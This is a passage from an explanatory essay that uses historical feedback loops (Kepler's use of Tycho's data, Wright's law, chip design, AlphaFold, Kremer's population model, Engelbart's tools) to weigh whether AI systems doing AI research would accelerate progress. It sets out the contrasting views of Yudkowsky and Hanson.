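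Too much sharing can also slow innovation. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900. Ford's Model T then beat them on price and range, and carmakers spent a century improving petrol engines instead. Millions of AI researchers that instantly copied one another's best results might similarly abandon promising methods too early.

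### Tycho's records and Kepler's laws

During the scientific revolution of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, people changed how they collected and used evidence. Starting in 1576, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent about 20 years measuring the positions of stars and planets from the island of Hven. He had no telescope, but he built large sighting instruments and kept improving them. His errors were typically one or two arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), compared with about ten for ancient observations.

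Johannes Kepler joined Tycho Brahe in 1600 and began working on the orbit of Mars. He started with a circular orbit in which the planet's speed varied, and fitted it to four of Tycho's observations. By his own account, he did this calculation at least 70 times by hand. The model gave Mars's direction to within about two arcminutes but put the planet at the wrong distance from the Sun. When he corrected the distance, the error in direction rose to eight arcminutes.

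Eight arcminutes is about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Kepler said he could have ignored an error this small if he had been using ancient observations. But he trusted Tycho's, so he gave up the idea of a circular orbit, and by 1605 he had found that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.

In 1619 he published a law that connects all the planets:

*T² = a³*

*T* is the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun, in years, and *a* is its average distance from the Sun, as a multiple of the Earth's. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and 1.52 cubed is about 3.5. Its year should therefore last the square root of that, or about 1.88 Earth years, which matches the observed length. The law also works for Uranus and Neptune, which astronomers discovered much later.

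Tycho had his excellent observations for years and still believed that the Sun moved round the Earth. Kepler was a very good reasoner, but before he had those observations, he explained the spacing of the planets with an elegant but wrong theory that nested five regular solids inside one another.

This loop was slow because Mars is best placed for observation only about once every 26 months, so Tycho's records covered just ten such occasions. A computer could have reduced Kepler's five years of calculation to minutes, but it couldn't have made those occasions more frequent. A better reasoner might have managed with fewer observations, but would still have needed some accurate enough to rule out a circle.

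Astronomers used what they learned to collect better data. Kepler worked out how lenses form images and published an improved telescope design in 1611. Later astronomers used telescopes of that kind to see much more. But one pass from new measurements to new theory and better instruments took decades.

Scientific progress accelerated over the following centuries, but the number of scientists also grew enormously. Hanson doubts that scientific thinking caused industrial growth, because it had appeared in many times and places before without much effect. He suspects the important change was the formation of networks of specialists, which only a large and dense enough economy could support.

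Kepler could only wait for the planets to move, but an AI system doing AI research can choose which experiments to run and, with enough compute, run many at once. However, its results may go out of date as methods change. Tycho's measurements didn't have this problem because the planets kept moving in the same way.

### Learning from production

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Later researchers found similar patterns in many industries, with different percentages, and now call the pattern Wright's law. For a 20% fall it is:

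*cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first × N^(−0.32)*

If the first aircraft costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth costs 64 and the eighth costs 51. After ten doublings, the 1,024th costs about 11.

The factory becomes more skilled as it builds more aircraft, but the same percentage gain takes longer each time. If a factory builds 100 aircraft a year, its total reaches 100 after one year, 200 after two, 400 after four and 800 after eight. The cost per aircraft roughly halves in the seven years it takes to get from 100 to 800, but the next halving requires a total of 6,400, which takes another 56 years.

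Falling costs can speed up progress, because the same budget buys more aircraft. Each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as many aircraft as the last one, and each aircraft is 20% cheaper, so the doubling costs 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times as much and, on a fixed budget, takes 1.6 times as long. The cost per aircraft would have to fall by half with each doubling to keep the pace constant, and by more than half for progress to accelerate.

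A company could escape this limit if lower prices brought in more buyers. But if cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, each 20% price cut would have to double annual sales just to keep the doublings at a steady pace. American aircraft output grew extremely fast in the Second World War because the government ordered more aircraft, not because of the learning loop itself.

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theory of growth based on learning from experience. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year for 15 years with almost no new investment. In Arrow's model, the economy gains experience by building new machines, and that experience makes production more efficient, but long-run growth still depends on a growing labour force.

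Steady cost declines caused by research elsewhere can also be mistaken for Wright's law. If an industry's output grows by a constant percentage each year, its cumulative output eventually does too, so these declines would appear to come from experience. Horndal is useful evidence because Arrow could largely rule out new equipment as the cause.

A data loop resembles this factory if each doubling of an AI system's practice cuts the compute needed per attempt by 20%. With a fixed stock of chips, the loop would slow down. The aircraft workers' ability to learn stayed roughly the same, but an AI system might acquire a better learning algorithm. If that raised the saving from 20% to 60% per doubling, each doubling would take 0.8 times as long as the one before, and the loop would speed up.

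### Chips that help design chips

Engineers use computers to lay out and check circuits far too complicated to draw by hand, and the resulting chips run the next generation of design software. Each pass through this feedback loop takes about two years, the time in which the number of transistors on a chip has typically doubled. That number has grown exponentially for half a century, but the doubling time has not shortened.

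In *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that even this steady pace required far more research. Doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the work, puts the average fall in research productivity for chips at 6.8% a year.

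A calculation from the same figures suggests that this is weaker evidence against acceleration than it first appears. At 6.8% a year, an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers takes about 43 years, and chip density doubled about 21 times in that period. Each doubling therefore needed about 15% more researchers than the last. If the number of researchers had also doubled with each doubling of density, each doubling would have taken 1.15/2, or about 57%, as long as the one before.

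By this simple calculation, progress would have accelerated sharply if researchers had run on computers, as Yudkowsky imagined. Actual progress didn't accelerate sharply because people still did most of the thinking, and their number grew much more slowly than the number of transistors.

The calculation leaves out the time researchers need to perfect manufacturing methods and the years companies need to build factories, however quickly anyone thinks. It also counts spending on equipment as if it were spending on researchers, because Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by wages. The calculation is best understood as evidence that ideas can get much harder to find without getting hard enough to stop a fully automated loop from accelerating.

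Research has become less productive in medicine too. NBER gives average annual declines in research productivity of 7.2% for heart disease and 5.2% for cancer. For the United States as a whole the figure is 5.3%, so research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews other evidence that innovation is getting harder.

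These declines alone can't show whether a feedback loop would fade. A better heart drug does very little to increase research into heart drugs, so medicine never had a strong loop. An AI system that does AI research more cheaply increases AI research directly, so chips are the closer comparison.

### Protein structures and AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. In 1971, scientists set up the Protein Data Bank to share the shapes they had measured, starting with seven. To add another, a laboratory usually had to purify the protein, grow it into crystals and study how the crystals scattered X-rays, which could take months or years. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 each, measuring them again would cost about $17 billion.

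DNA sequencing supplied the other data. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species gives clues to its shape. Scientists could make such comparisons on a large scale only because sequencing had become cheap. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007. It fell to under $8,000 over the next four years, and then the decline slowed to roughly its earlier pace.

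That burst came from machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. Data collection accelerated, but the cause was a redesigned instrument, and the gain was largely a one-off.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on both kinds of data. In 2020 it entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which computer scientists predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the hardest category, the first AlphaFold had scored a little under 60 out of 100 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87. The archive had not grown nearly enough in two years to explain the difference, most of which came from people redesigning the software.

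Later work on OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, suggests that the redesign also reduced the amount of data needed. Its developers got almost the same accuracy with about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the training set. The archive held about that many structures by the end of the 1990s. But a random sample from today's archive is more varied than the whole archive was then. The program would also have needed DNA sequences and compute that nobody had at the time.

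Yudkowsky had used protein structure prediction as an example of a problem an AI system might solve after improving itself far enough. A specialised program, designed by people and trained on measurements that thousands of laboratories had made over half a century, reached that milestone first. This supports those who stress the value of data, although the archive of measurements had existed for decades before anyone found a good enough way to learn from it.

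AlphaFold 2 also went through a short data loop. DeepMind used an early version to predict the structures of about 350,000 sequences, then added the parts predicted with high confidence to the training data, which improved the final program. Its predictions now help laboratories interpret new measurements. The number of predicted structures has grown to more than 200 million, but laboratories still measure structures at a fairly steady rate of at most a few tens of thousands a year.

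Few kinds of work have anything like this archive. Journals required scientists to deposit their structures, everyone used a common format, and the physics of protein folding doesn't change. An AI company's records of its training runs might be the nearest equivalent, since they connect each method to a measured result. But most of those records are private, and the best methods change every few years.

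### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used a much longer history to argue that population growth and technological progress reinforce each other. More people have more ideas, any of which can benefit everyone, and better technology feeds more people. As Ord describes it, Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size.

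If *P* is the population and *k* is a constant, that gives:

*dP/dt = kP²*

This is the basic growth equation with a power of 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Growth accelerated most in the most recent part of that history, when human brains changed little. The acceleration came from more minds and more accumulated knowledge.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off several populations from one another. By about 1500, the largest region, the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Muthukrishna and Henrich's *Innovation in the Collective Brain* similarly treats innovation as a product of whole societies and their social networks. But Kremer's four or five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate,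 crops and animals.

The acceleration has since ended. The world's population took about 123 years to double from one billion to two billion in 1927. The next doubling, to four billion in 1974, took only 47 years, but the one after that took 48. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve like Kremer's to past population figures and found that it went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

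Growth slowed because people who became richer and better educated chose to have fewer children. Technology kept improving, but it no longer increased the population as it once had. Ord's result about generation times also explains why growth could not follow the curve forever, since people take many years to grow up and have children.

AI systems don't have that limit, since a developer can start another copy in moments. But the population loop shows that a link can hold for thousands of years and then weaken within a few decades, for reasons other than a shortage of ideas.

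### The cases together

| Case | What improved | What fed back | Length of one pass | Did growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains and culture | Learning ability and shared knowledge | Knowledge favoured better learners, who added to it | About a generation | Yes, mostly after brains stopped growing |
| Astronomy | Predictions and instruments | Theory improved telescopes | Decades | Yes, but with many more scientists |
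| Aircraft production | Cost per aircraft | Experience, and sales at lower prices | Months to years | Not from learning alone |
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | Better computers for design | About two years | No, growth was exponential |
| Protein structures | Accuracy of predictions | Predictions used as data | Years for measurements, less for training | One large jump |
| World population | Number of people and technology | More people had more ideas | About a generation | Yes, until the twentieth century |

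These cases are all famous because something important came of them, so they make feedback loops look more powerful than they usually are. Kepler also kept a weather diary for many years, hoping to connect the weather with the positions of the planets. He reasoned just as carefully and had plenty of data, but the connection didn't exist.

Hanson finds a closer parallel to AI in the work of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, the team demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing, years before most people had seen a computer. Yet the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

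Hanson concluded that a few brilliant ideas are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of users. Yudkowsky thought the loop was too weak, because better tools did not change the team's brains. Both explanations fit the failure, and both men could also explain the success of human evolution.

The choice of cases matters because different cases lead people to different forecasts. Yudkowsky complained that the futurist Ray Kurzweil compared AI with the steady progress of computer chips, Hanson compared it with farming and industry, and another writer compared it with failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky preferred to study what causes each loop to grow. Hanson replied that causal explanations need testing too, and that economists had already tested many of theirs against a wide range of growth.

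The evidence from human evolution has a still deeper selection bias. If intelligence almost never evolves, anyone studying the question still lives on a planet where it did. People would therefore find a fairly smooth path from apes to themselves in the fossil record even if nearly every similar path elsewhere had failed to produce intelligence.

A fairer test would start with every set of tools that were used to improve one another, including the forgotten ones, and count how many kept accelerating. Hanson judged that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had caused a large and lasting increase in the world economy's growth rate.
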